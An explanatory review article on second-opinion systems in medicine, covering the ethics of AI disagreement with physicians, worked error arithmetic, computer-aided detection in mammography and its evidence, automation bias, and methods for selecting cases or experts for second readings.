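# Second-opinion systems in clinical and expert decision-making: design, evidence and over-reliance

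## What a second opinion is and how an algorithm can give one

A second opinion is a further judgement on a case that an expert has already judged. In medicine it usually comes from another physician, who looks at the same scan, tissue sample or notes and then confirms the diagnosis, disputes it, or decides there is not yet enough evidence for one. Software can now give second opinions too, and has done so longest in breast screening. There, as in child protection, bail decisions and fingerprint examination, someone must decide what to do when the expert and the algorithm disagree.

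A second-opinion system is a tool whose judgement people compare with an expert's, either to confirm the expert's judgement or to prompt further review. The first opinion is whichever judgement is recorded before anyone sees the other, and it may come from a person or an algorithm.

### Why experts ask for another opinion

The most obvious reason to seek a second opinion is that experts make mistakes. *A Safety-II approach to learn from practice variation in the diagnostic process*, a study of emergency care, cites diagnostic error rates of 5 to 15 per cent from earlier research. A colleague who examines the case afresh may catch some of those errors. If the colleague reaches the same diagnosis, the first physician has reason to be more confident in it.

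Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, sort second opinions by what prompts them. A patient may ask for one, typically because they doubt the diagnosis or wonder whether the proposed treatment is necessary. A physician may ask a colleague, often so informally that the request is hard to tell from ordinary consultation. The type of case may also trigger a second opinion automatically, whatever anyone thinks of the first. German breast screening requires one because physicians vary a good deal in how they read mammograms, and because a false alarm can lead to a needless biopsy and a miss delays treatment. Kempt and Nagel call this kind institutional and include in it case conferences, where several specialties discuss one cancer patient. In all these settings, they expect the second physician to take as much care as if there were no first diagnosis,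 and the first physician to share all the evidence, including any against the original diagnosis.

*Defensive medicine in dermatological practice* describes how pathologists seek second opinions out of a duty of care, but often also to protect themselves from blame, and how this adds considerably to the workload. An algorithm can give an opinion on every case within seconds, which no department's staff could do.

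### Who sees what, and when

The same software can have quite different effects depending on who sees its output and when. Most systems follow one of five designs.

| Design | First opinion | Who sees the tool's output, and when | What follows a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts to the same expert | The expert, after an unaided look | The same expert, on a second look | The expert keeps or changes the decision |
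| Selection for a second expert | One expert | The department, when it decides which cases need another reading | A second expert reads the selected cases; the rest get one reading |
| Check after the human decision | One or more experts, who have cleared the case | An expert, only if the tool gives a cleared case a high score | The expert reopens the case |
| AI in place of one of two readers | A human reader and the tool, separately | Whoever settles the case, once both readings exist | Further human review |
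| Written critique of a plan | The clinician who wrote the diagnosis or plan | The same clinician, while the plan can still change | The clinician revises the plan or leaves it |

Two of these designs grew out of double reading, in which two people judge the same case. When they disagree, many screening programmes use arbitration, a further review by one or more people that settles the decision. In screening, the decision is usually whether to recall the person, meaning call them back for more tests. An AI can replace one reader and leave arbitration to people, or it can select the cases that need a second reader. The written critique, the newest of the five designs, relies on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can read case notes and write diagnoses, plans or critiques.

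Prompts and critiques go back to the person who may have made the mistake, and that person can dismiss them without anyone else knowing. The other designs can bring in someone who has not yet judged the case, but this takes more staff time. The designs also differ in which errors they can correct. A check that reopens only cleared cases can find a missed cancer, but it cannot remove a false alarm that the expert has raised.

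### Whether an AI can be a peer

Clinicians who compare an algorithm to a colleague disagree about how expert that colleague would be. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study on melanoma, highly experienced clinicians described turning to AI in the few cases where they were still unsure. Some likened this to asking someone with more expertise, others to asking a peer or a less expert colleague.

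Kempt and Nagel argue that the comparison fails. Two physicians with the same evidence and similar training are peers in the philosophical sense, meaning that neither has a claim to be believed over the other. Kempt and Nagel adopt the "equal weight" view of disagreement, under which a physician should become less confident in a conclusion on learning that a peer has reached a different one. The two physicians can then exchange reasons, and one may persuade the other or both may conclude that they need another test. The physician in charge is responsible for the final decision and so must justify setting the colleague's view aside.

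A physician cannot have this exchange with an AI, because its output depends only on the data and no argument will change it. Adjusting the system's parameters until the result looks sensible would defeat the purpose of having a check. Kempt and Nagel argue that explanation methods do not solve the problem either. LIME, for example, estimates which features of a case most influenced the output, but the physician has to interpret those features using the same assumptions that the second opinion was meant to test. The burden of proof therefore shifts to the physician, who is not allowed to ignore the AI's output and cannot argue with it. Kempt and Nagel compare this to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a contrary diagnosis and dies before explaining it. The colleague's record alone would not entitle the first physician to adopt that diagnosis.

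Kempt and Nagel argue that even a highly accurate tool does not earn deference if it cannot give reasons. In their view, a good track record can decide a dispute in one side's favour but cannot resolve it, and somebody must be able to answer for the diagnosis. This argument is more about responsibility than accuracy, so it may not persuade a patient who mainly wants the right diagnosis. LLMs complicate it further because they give written reasons and revise them when challenged. But those reasons may not show how the system reached its answer, and the software still cannot bear responsibility.

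Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement". If the diagnosis from an autonomous AI system "contradicts the initial diagnosis of the physician-in-charge", this "shall count as disagreement requiring a second opinion of another physician". If the two diagnoses match, no further step is necessary. The paper's introduction describes the trigger more loosely, as an AI opinion that deviates "too far" from the physician's. The difference matters when diagnoses come in grades, because someone then has to decide how large a gap counts as disagreement.

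The rule also requires the physician to diagnose first. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a short companion piece, Kempt and Nagel (2021) expect some physicians to let the machine answer first and fit their own diagnosis to it. As a remedy, they suggest professional ethics or software that responds only to a diagnosis already made. They accept that the rule loses some of the speed that makes AI attractive, and they exempt places with no doctor available, where an unchecked diagnosis may be better than none.

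Critics object to the part of the rule that deals with agreement. Jongsma and Sand (2022) argue in *Agree to disagree* that a matching answer needs as much justification as a conflicting one, because two parties can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons or by coincidence. If a physician cannot find out why the AI reached its answer, it is naive to call that answer a confirmation. Treating agreement and disagreement consistently would then mean sending every case to another physician, and the promised time saving would disappear.

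The same two critics returned to the subject in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026). They describe a hypothetical 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI recommends full-dose blood thinners, but the doctor prefers to monitor. Calling in another physician takes time the patient may not have, and that physician might propose yet another treatment. The doctor might do better to take the AI's output as a reason for a short course of treatment, a compromise neither had suggested. They conclude that no standard protocol fits all disagreements. The example is only a limited challenge to Kempt and Nagel's rule, which was written for diagnosis, because it concerns treatment, where values and risks differ from patient to patient. The objection about agreement is more serious, and its strength depends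 on how often the physician and the tool are wrong together.

### A thousand cases

Suppose an expert answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a skin lesion is a melanoma, and gets 300 wrong. A tool answers the same questions and gets 200 wrong. If their errors are independent, the tool is as likely to be wrong on the questions the expert missed as on the others, so it will be wrong on a fifth of those 300, or 60.

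| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 560 | 140 | 700 |
| Expert wrong | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The expert and the algorithm disagree on 380 cases, 240 where only the expert is wrong and 140 where only the algorithm is. These cases go to review, and the 620 on which they agree do not. Each question has only two possible answers, so when both are wrong, they agree, and their 60 shared errors are never reviewed. A reviewer who got every disagreement right would therefore reduce the expert's 300 errors to 60.

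Real reviewers make mistakes. A reviewer who is right in 70 per cent of the disputed cases would leave 114 errors there, for a total of 174. The tool alone makes 200 errors, so the 380 extra reviews would reduce the total by only 26. If the reviewer is right in fewer than about 63 per cent of the disputed cases, the arrangement produces more errors than the tool alone.

Experts and algorithms seldom make errors independently. A blurred image or an unusual presentation can mislead both, and developers often train the algorithm on experts' own labels. If the expert and the tool share 120 errors instead of 60, with the same error rates as before, they disagree on only 260 cases. Each additional shared error removes two cases from review, one in which only the expert would have been wrong and one in which only the tool would have been. The unreviewed group grows from 620 to 740, and the share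 of it that is wrong rises from just under 10 per cent to 16. The system appears to improve because the workload falls and the agreement rate rises, but it catches fewer errors.

Rosenbacke, Melhus, McKee and colleagues (2024), in *AI and XAI second opinion*, use the term false confirmation for cases where an AI erroneously validates a wrong human decision. They see its frequency as the central issue in the dispute between Kempt and Nagel and their critics. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to*, a response to an analysis of their group's data, tabulated 1,508 readings by 109 physicians in a melanoma experiment. The physicians judged lesions unaided and, at least two weeks later, with an AI's advice and explanation. The unaided physicians were wrong in 509 readings and the AI in 296, close to the proportions in the example. If their errors had been independent, both would have been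 wrong in about 100 readings. Both were wrong in 150, which was 15 per cent of the readings on which they agreed.

Wies and colleagues describe the physicians' and the AI's errors as independent because the physicians had not seen the AI's advice when they first diagnosed. The advice therefore could not have influenced those diagnoses, but some lesions are hard for both, so their errors can still coincide. In the doctoral thesis *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, Rosenbacke (2025) had estimated how often both were wrong without the full data. Multiplying the two error rates gave 6.6 per cent of readings, whereas the actual figure is just under 10 per cent.

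In Rosenbacke's own experiment, eleven physicians made 330 diagnoses of recurrent ear infections in children, and false confirmation accounted for more than two-thirds of all errors. With so few physicians, the proportion could easily differ elsewhere. A high share is plausible, though, because errors that provoke a disagreement have a chance of being corrected.

Which side is more likely to be right in a disagreement also varies. In the melanoma data, the tool was right in 359 of 505 disagreements. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* found nearly the reverse in children with brittle bones. The radiologists were right in 76 of the 86 instances where five or more of them contradicted the AI. Counting only disagreements with a solid majority of radiologists favours the humans, but a reviewer who had learned from the melanoma tool to side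 with the AI would have done badly with this one.

### Measures and biases

A single accuracy figure counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equal errors, so researchers report several measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the process flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the process clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition. Unlike the other two, it depends heavily on how common the condition is.

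If 300 of 1,000 people have a disease, a tool with 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity flags 270 of them and 70 healthy people, for a positive predictive value of 79 per cent. If only 10 of the 1,000 have the disease, the tool flags 9 of them and 99 healthy people, and the value drops to 8 per cent. Because the disease is usually rare among people screened, most alarms in screening are false even with a good tool, and an expert who sees a long run of false alarms may start to dismiss the true ones as well.

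Most tools produce a score, and someone has to choose the operating point, the score above which the tool flags a case. Lowering it finds more true cases but also raises more false alarms. A trial can therefore show higher sensitivity simply because the tool flags more people, so readers also need the specificity to interpret the gain.

People can also make errors in how they respond to the output. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer on chest X-rays, radiologists missed 2.7 per cent of abnormal cases without AI and between 20.7 and 33.0 per cent when the AI wrongly reported no abnormality. Anchoring means staying too close to whichever opinion one saw or formed first. It can lead a clinician to accept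 the machine's opinion too readily, but it can just as easily lead one who has already committed to a diagnosis to dismiss a correct objection. Following the tool when it is wrong is called over-reliance, and rejecting it when it is right is called under-reliance.

### What a fair test compares

The usual experiment compares experts who have the tool with experts working alone. The expert-alone results are needed to measure over-reliance as well as improvement, because experts can make the same mistakes as the tool without seeing its output. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation, physicians who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations. Physicians who never saw the AI's output also gave its wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 consultations, and the difference was not statistically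 significant. Many of the errors that appeared to be copied from the AI would probably have happened anyway.

The accuracy of the tool alone matters just as much, but reports of human-AI teams often omit it. Radiologists in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study in mammography, made the correct decision 61 per cent of the time without AI and 65 per cent with it. The AI's own suggestions were correct 73 per cent of the time. The melanoma physicians improved from 66 to 73 per cent with AI, while the tool alone scored 80 per cent. In both experiments, the experts improved but were still less accurate than the tool alone, so accuracy was not a reason to keep them in charge. There can be other good reasons, such as responsibility or knowledge of the patient that the tool lacks.

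The comparison researchers most easily leave out is an expert who takes a second look without the tool. Anyone who reopens a case may change their answer, whatever the software shows. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, students who reconsidered their diagnoses kept the original in 83 per cent of cases, and those who switched were as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. Experienced clinicians may do better, which is a reason to measure how a second look alone affects their accuracy. If the tool chooses which cases go to a second expert, the matching control is a second expert who reads the same number of cases, chosen without the tool.

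*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* suggests how much this control could matter. Clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images and then saw the AI's recommendation. They corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46, the AI had agreed with their original diagnosis, so bad advice did not cause the change. A second look can presumably also lead clinicians to correct some errors without the AI's help. In all but five of the 384 corrections, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation, so the tool very likely accounts for many of them, but the number can't be determined without a group that looked twice unaided.

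## Early computer prompts in mammography, 1998 to 2015

Computer-aided detection (CAD) was the first second-opinion software that doctors used on a large scale. It searches a mammogram for possible signs of cancer, mainly masses and small calcium deposits called calcifications, and marks where it finds them. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first system for mammography in 1998, after promising results on selected sets of images. Only one radiologist reads most American mammograms, and CAD added a second check without requiring another radiologist.

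Uptake of computer-aided detection (CAD) was slow until insurers paid for it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used CAD on fewer than 5 per cent of US screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74 per cent of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Lehman and colleagues put the annual cost of CAD at more than $400 million.

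### The intended procedure

The radiologist first reads the mammogram unaided, then displays the software's marks on a screen or paper printout and looks again at each marked area. They recall the woman if a mark draws their attention to something suspicious that they overlooked, and ignore marks on harmless tissue. An area that already worried them remains a concern even if the software has not marked it.

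The last step follows from CAD's purpose. Eugenio Alberdi, who studied CAD's effects on readers, explained in AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers* that it was meant to detect features, not to evaluate them or advise on recall. A radiologist who follows the procedure exactly can therefore only add recalls, so sensitivity cannot fall and specificity cannot rise.

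### Why most marks are false

Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer and that a radiologist working alone finds 4 of them. The software marks 90% of cancers and puts two false marks on each woman's images. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) gives roughly these rates for ImageChecker, a widely studied CAD system. For every 1,000 women, the radiologist must examine 2,000 false marks, or about 440 for each cancer the software marks. Since the radiologist would have found four of the five cancers anyway, the marks can help find at most one more. Lehman and colleagues reach a similar estimate of 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each additional cancer, even on an optimistic view of what CAD can find.

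The same software looks much better in a laboratory, where cancers make up a far larger share of the cases. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 earlier mammograms, 31 of them from women with interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one. The radiologists identified the cancer in 42 per cent of readings with CAD and 32 per cent without it, and they recalled 24 per cent of the cases without cancer with CAD and 17 per cent without it. That may be worthwhile when a quarter of the women have cancer, but if the same changes carried over to screening, they would mean about 140 more recalls for each additional cancer found.

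### Three large studies

The first large study of CAD in everyday practice appeared in 2007. A team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, collected 429,345 screening mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in three US states. Seven facilities adopted CAD during those years, so the team could compare their results before and after. It also used cancer registries to find women who were diagnosed with cancer within a year of a negative screen.

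Lehman and colleagues examined 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists had read 495,818 of them with CAD and 129,807 without. The study addressed two possible objections to the earlier work: that it relied on film and that radiologists were still learning to use the software.

CADET II, a British trial led by Fiona Gilbert, tested whether one reader with CAD could replace two without it. Double reading was already routine in Britain. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports that the trial randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centres to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both. About 28 in every 30 women were assigned to both, which let the researchers compare the two methods on the same films.

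| Study | Comparison | Sensitivity without CAD | Sensitivity with CAD | Recall rate without CAD | Recall rate with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton's team | Seven facilities before and after adopting CAD | 80.4% | 84.0% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Lehman and colleagues | Readings without and with CAD | 87.3% | 85.3% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| CADET II | Two readers without CAD, one reader with it | 87.7% | 87.2% | 3.4% | 3.9% |

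After the seven facilities in Fenton's study adopted CAD, biopsies rose by a fifth, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms, while cancer detection barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20. The rise in sensitivity could easily have been chance, because the CAD period included only 156 mammograms from women with cancer. The rise in recalls, 31 more women per 1,000, was far too large to put down to chance. If each extra recall came from one false mark, radiologists were still correctly dismissing more than 98 per cent of the false marks. The team estimated that CAD led to 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer found. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes at the facilities as the cause, but the results held when the team left out the first three months of use.

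CAD did seem to help radiologists find ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), a growth of abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts. DCIS often shows up as calcifications, which the software was good at marking. In Fenton's facilities, DCIS rose from 28 to 37 per cent of detected cancers. Lehman and colleagues also found more DCIS with CAD, 1.2 cases per 1,000 women compared with 0.9 without it, but no more invasive cancer. Finding DCIS may prevent some invasive cancers later. But DCIS usually progresses slowly, so finding more of it probably saves fewer lives than finding the same number of invasive cancers would.

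Lehman and colleagues found no improvement with CAD on any measure of accuracy, even after excluding each radiologist's first year of using it. Recalls did not rise either, perhaps because radiologists had learned to discount the marks. More worryingly, among 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was 83.3 per cent with it and 89.6 per cent without. CAD should not lower sensitivity if radiologists follow the intended procedure, since the marks can only add recalls. But this was a subgroup analysis, and the radiologists may have used CAD on harder cases. Half of them used it for at least 93 per cent of their readings, which left few unaided readings to compare. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about the result.

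### One reader with CAD against two

In CADET II, single reading with CAD appeared to do about as well as double reading. Among the women whose films were read both ways, double reading found 199 of 227 cancers and single reading with CAD found 198. These totals imply that 170 cancers were found by both methods, 29 only by double reading, and 28 only by single reading with CAD. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008) explains that the sensitivities in the table are too high for both methods because data on interval cancers were not yet complete.

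The American studies compared CAD with no CAD, mostly where one radiologist read each mammogram, whereas CADET II compared CAD with a second reader. CADET II had no group in which one reader worked without CAD, so it could not measure directly what CAD added. That can be estimated from earlier research, which had found that double reading increases cancer detection by 4 to 14 per cent. If that held in the trial, one unaided reader would have found between 175 and 191 of the cancers, and CAD would have added between 7 and 23.

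This estimate conflicts with the American results less than it seems to. Only 57 cancers were found by just one of the two methods, and chance alone could shift the difference between the methods by about 15 cancers in either direction. Double reading might have been ahead by up to 8 per cent, in which case CAD could have added little or nothing. The setting may also have helped CAD. Readers in the British trial had four days of training with CAD and used a newer version of the software than Fenton's facilities had. They also recalled far fewer women to begin with, which suggests that they were stricter about what counted as suspicious.

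Other evidence was mixed. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes an American comparison in which CAD improved a single reader's sensitivity with only a small rise in recalls. *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?* (Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues, 2011) cites a meta-analysis in which adding CAD to a single reader significantly increased recalls but not cancer detection. Adding a second human reader increased detection and reduced recalls, particularly with arbitration. Gilbert wanted arbitration when readers used CAD, to keep recalls down.

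The half-point difference in recall rate was enough to make CAD more expensive than the reader it replaced. Guerriero and colleagues calculated that an average-sized British screening unit would save £1,176 in reading time per 1,000 women but spend £764 on assessing the extra recalls and £664 on equipment, maintenance and training, for a net cost of about £250. Their model assumed that a reader takes no longer with CAD than without it. That assumption favoured CAD, because an earlier study, reported in *CAD falls short of double reading for breast cancer detection* (Ridley, 2005), had found single reading with CAD significantly slower. However, CAD would have saved money if all the readers were radiologists, whose time costs more. The British screening programme had not adopted CAD in place of a second reader when the analysis appeared.

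### When the software marks nothing

Alberdi, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini and Peter Ayton studied what readers do when CAD misses a cancer. They began with data from an earlier British trial in which 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without CAD. The prompts had made no significant difference to average sensitivity or specificity, yet about 28 per cent of recall decisions differed between the two conditions. Some of that was ordinary inconsistency, but readers who had been unsure about a normal case also tended to move towards clearing it once they had CAD, apparently because a lack of marks reassured them.

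That trial contained too few cancers that CAD had missed, so the team assembled a new set of 60 cases, half of them cancers. CAD had marked the right place in 10 of the cancers, only the wrong places in 11, and nothing in 9. Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged the cases with the CAD output, and nobody warned them that the software would do unusually badly. They recalled 52 per cent of the cancers. To find out whether the cases were simply hard, the team gave them to 19 other readers without CAD, who recalled 68 per cent of the cancers.

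| Cases | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that CAD marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers that CAD marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no CAD marks | 21% | 46% |
| Normal cases with CAD marks | 92% | 87% |
| Normal cases with no CAD marks | 94% | 88% |

The largest gap, 25 percentage points, was on the cancers with no marks. Experienced readers later judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those six cancers, readers with CAD recalled 33 per cent of the unmarked cancers and readers without it recalled 54 per cent.

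The team did not assign readers to the two groups at random, because it planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The readers with CAD were not obviously less qualified, since 12 of the 20 were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it. But the readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every category, even when CAD had marked the cancer correctly, so part of the gap may reflect a general reluctance to recall. Reluctance alone would not easily explain why the gap was much wider for unmarked cancers.

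Some readers did not notice how poorly CAD was performing. Only ten returned a questionnaire, but four of them thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial. Five found its prompts more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest that missing marks could mislead readers in two ways. A reader may search an unmarked mammogram less thoroughly and miss the cancer. Or the reader may see something doubtful and decide that it is harmless because CAD has not marked it, which means using CAD as a diagnostic tool. Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty dismissing breast CAD* quotes a similar warning from the radiologist Stamatia Destounis, who thought CAD could lead an undecided reader not to investigate further.

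Readers can reasonably take some reassurance when CAD marks nothing. Suppose it examines 10,000 women, 50 of whom have cancer. It marks 45 of the cancers and leaves the other 5 women with no marks, along with about 30 per cent of the healthy women. About 1.7 per 1,000 of the women with no marks have cancer, compared with 5 per 1,000 overall and 6.4 per 1,000 of the women with marks. The absence of marks therefore changes the odds of cancer more than their presence does.

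These averages, however, do not reflect how CAD performs on the faint shadows that make a reader hesitate. In the study of interval cancers, CAD correctly marked 10 of the 11 cancers that reviewers thought the original reader should have seen, but only 5 of the 20 that had shown minimal signs. The absence of a mark is therefore much weaker evidence against cancer when the signs are subtle, which is also when a reader is most likely to be unsure.

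The problem would arise less often in practice than in the experiment, where CAD had missed two-thirds of the cancers. If CAD missed a tenth of cancers and readers' sensitivity on those fell by 20 percentage points, overall sensitivity would fall by 2 points, which could still cancel out a modest gain elsewhere. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study in which radiologists were less likely to act on visible masses that CAD had left unmarked. Later experiments, summarised in *The message matters*, also found that readers missed more cancers when the software failed.

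### How later systems differ

Developers of early CAD mostly specified which image features the software should look for. Later systems use deep learning, which learns the features from many mammograms with known outcomes. The error rates of early CAD are therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of current tools.

Early CAD usually either marked an area or left it unmarked, while many later systems estimate how suspicious an area is and give the whole examination a score. A department can use that score to decide who reads a case, as the Swedish MASAI trial did when choosing which mammograms needed a second radiologist. A low score is then meant to reassure, and the safety of using scores this way depends on how many cancers receive low ones.

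## Choosing which cases a second expert reads

Double reading of mammograms takes a lot of work for each extra cancer it finds. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis in which two readers found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one. At that rate, it takes about 2,300 second readings to find one additional cancer. If software could pick out the cases where a second reading might change the result, radiologists could skip the second reading for most of the others, but it is hard to recognise those cases before anyone has read them twice.

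### Predicting where doctors will disagree

One approach is to send a second expert the cases on which doctors are likely to disagree. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) trained software to predict disagreement from photographs of the retina. Doctors had graded the photographs from 1 to 5 for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Patients at grade 3 or above need to see a specialist promptly. On more than a fifth of the photographs, some doctors gave a grade below 3 and others gave 3 or above.

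Their main measure of disagreement is the chance that two grades drawn at random from those given to a photograph will differ. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of doctors who chose each grade, the measure is 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄² + p₅²). It is 0 when all the doctors agree and 0.5 when they split evenly between two grades.

To predict this number, Raghu and colleagues trained a model directly on disagreement scores. The obvious alternative is to train a diagnostic classifier, which estimates how likely each grade is, and calculate the disagreement from those estimates. The two methods can give different answers because doctors often know things about a patient that the photograph does not show.

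Suppose two equally large groups of patients have identical photographs but different medical histories. After reading the histories, every doctor refers all the patients in the first group and none in the second, so doctors never disagree about a patient. A classifier that sees only the photographs learns that half of these patients are referred. This gives a disagreement score of 0.5, the same as for a photograph on which doctors are evenly split. A model trained on the disagreement scores themselves correctly predicts zero, because every score for these patients is zero.

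Raghu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let x be the photograph, o everything the doctors see, Y the grade and U the measure of disagreement. The classifier method computes U(E[Y | x]), which averages over patients and then measures disagreement. The direct method computes E[U(E[Y | o]) | x], which measures disagreement for each patient and then averages. Because U is concave, the first quantity is at least as large as the second, and it is larger whenever the hidden information affects the doctors' grades. The proof assumes ideal models, so it gives the direction of the classifier's error but not how much a clinic would gain by avoiding it.

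The direct model was modestly better on the retinal photographs. Given one photograph with high disagreement and one with low, it ranked them correctly 78.1 per cent of the time, compared with 73.4 per cent for the ordinary classifier and 76.6 per cent for an improved version.

Doctors can also agree on a wrong grade, so the researchers ran a second test on photographs that three doctors had discussed until they reached a consensus. Most of these photographs also had more than ten individual grades. The best direct model scored 81.0 per cent at predicting where the most common individual grade would differ from the consensus, against 79.0 for the best classifier. The models also ranked photographs by how far individual grades strayed from the consensus. The direct models did about as well as a ranking based on five doctors' grades, and the classifiers did about as well as one based on four.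 The researchers did not test whether sending the top-ranked patients to a second doctor improved their diagnoses.

### Choosing whom to ask

A second opinion also depends on who gives it. De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski (2022), in *Doubting AI Predictions*, propose asking the expert most likely to contradict an AI's recommendation, so that the person in charge hears a serious case against it.

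Their method starts from a record of past yes-or-no judgements by a group of experts. Developers train the AI on all these judgements together, without telling it who made which. For a new case x, the AI predicts d̂(x), which is either 0 or 1, and the task is to find an expert h whose own judgement d_h(x) would be different. De-Arteaga and colleagues offer two ways to do this:

- **Separate models.** Developers train one model per expert. If the AI's answer is yes, the system picks the expert whose model gives the lowest probability of yes. If the answer is no, it picks the one with the highest. When no expert's model falls on the other side of the decision threshold, the system need not ask anyone.
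- **Influence.** The system calculates how the AI's prediction would shift if each expert's past judgements counted slightly more in its training. It then picks the expert who would push the prediction furthest in the opposite direction. This works with fewer past cases per expert, because there is only one model to train.

The test used 98 sets of measurements from images of the cervix, which six physicians had each rated for quality. The physicians disagreed on about 65 of them. In those cases, the influence method picked a dissenting physician 72 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the separate models, a difference of about five cases. The influence method also spread its requests more evenly among the physicians, which would matter in a department where a physician who often disagrees with the others could otherwise get all the extra work.

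An expert may disagree with the AI even when the AI is right. If five of the six physicians would agree with the AI and the system always selects the sixth, the person making the decision sees one opinion on each side and may think the case is evenly balanced. They would need to know how the system chose the expert, and perhaps how many others it predicted would agree with the AI. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not test whether anyone made better decisions with these recommendations.

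### Cases an algorithm cannot tell apart

An expert's opinion is most useful when the expert knows something the algorithm does not. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, developed a test for such knowledge and applied it to 3,617 patients who arrived at three hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Emergency physicians had to decide whether to admit each patient. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score helps with that decision by combining nine facts, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin level, into a number from 0 to 23. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely be sent home.

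On average, the physicians seemed to add little to the score. They admitted 86 per cent of patients, although only about 42 per cent needed urgent treatment for the bleeding, died within 30 days, or returned to hospital soon after going home. The physicians' decisions had a sensitivity of 99 per cent and a specificity of 24 per cent, while admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have given a sensitivity of 98 per cent and a specificity of 33 per cent.

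However, averages can hide knowledge that matters for particular patients. Any algorithm that uses only the nine facts must treat patients who share all nine alike. If the patients whom physicians admit within such a group do worse than those they send home, the physicians must be using other information, perhaps from examining the patient. But 2,893 of the patients fell into 669 such groups, and most groups were too small to test.

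Alur and colleagues therefore form larger groups in which the patients differ, but not in ways that help an algorithm predict their outcomes. They first choose a class of models F that a hospital might realistically use. A group S is "α-indistinguishable" if |Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α for every model f in F, where X is the patient's data, Y is the outcome and α is a small tolerance. This means that within the group, each model's predictions are at most very weakly related to outcomes. With F limited to decision trees of up to three levels, they needed only seven groups.

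The test is whether the physicians' decisions are still related to outcomes within a group. Suppose that 40 of the 100 patients in a group will have a bad outcome, and the physicians admit 80 patients, including 38 of those 40. About 48 per cent of the admitted patients have a bad outcome, compared with 10 per cent of those sent home, so the physicians' decisions contain information that the models' predictions lack. The covariance between decision and outcome is 0.38 − 0.80 × 0.40, or 0.06. Alur and colleagues prove that adding the expert's judgement within a group reduces the mean squared error of the predictions by at least four times the squared covariance, minus 2α. In this example, the guaranteed reduction is about 0.014 before subtracting 2α, from a starting error of 0.24.

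In the real data, the physicians' decisions carried extra information within the groups. But using those decisions to predict outcomes for 724 held-out patients only reduced the error from 0.144 to 0.136, which could easily be chance. The extra information was concentrated in some groups, so a hospital might do better to ask physicians about patients in those groups and follow a fixed rule for the rest.

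One such policy leaves the decision to physicians for a single group of patients and automates it for the other 86 per cent. Among 1,000 patients, 420 of whom will have a bad outcome, it would avoid about 136 unnecessary admissions compared with the physicians alone but send home about 10 more patients who needed care. Its sensitivity is 97.4 per cent, below the 99 per cent expected under guidelines, and the researchers caution against using it in practice. A safer policy automatically admits the 7.6 per cent of patients at highest risk, all of whom the physicians admitted anyway, and leaves the other decisions to them.

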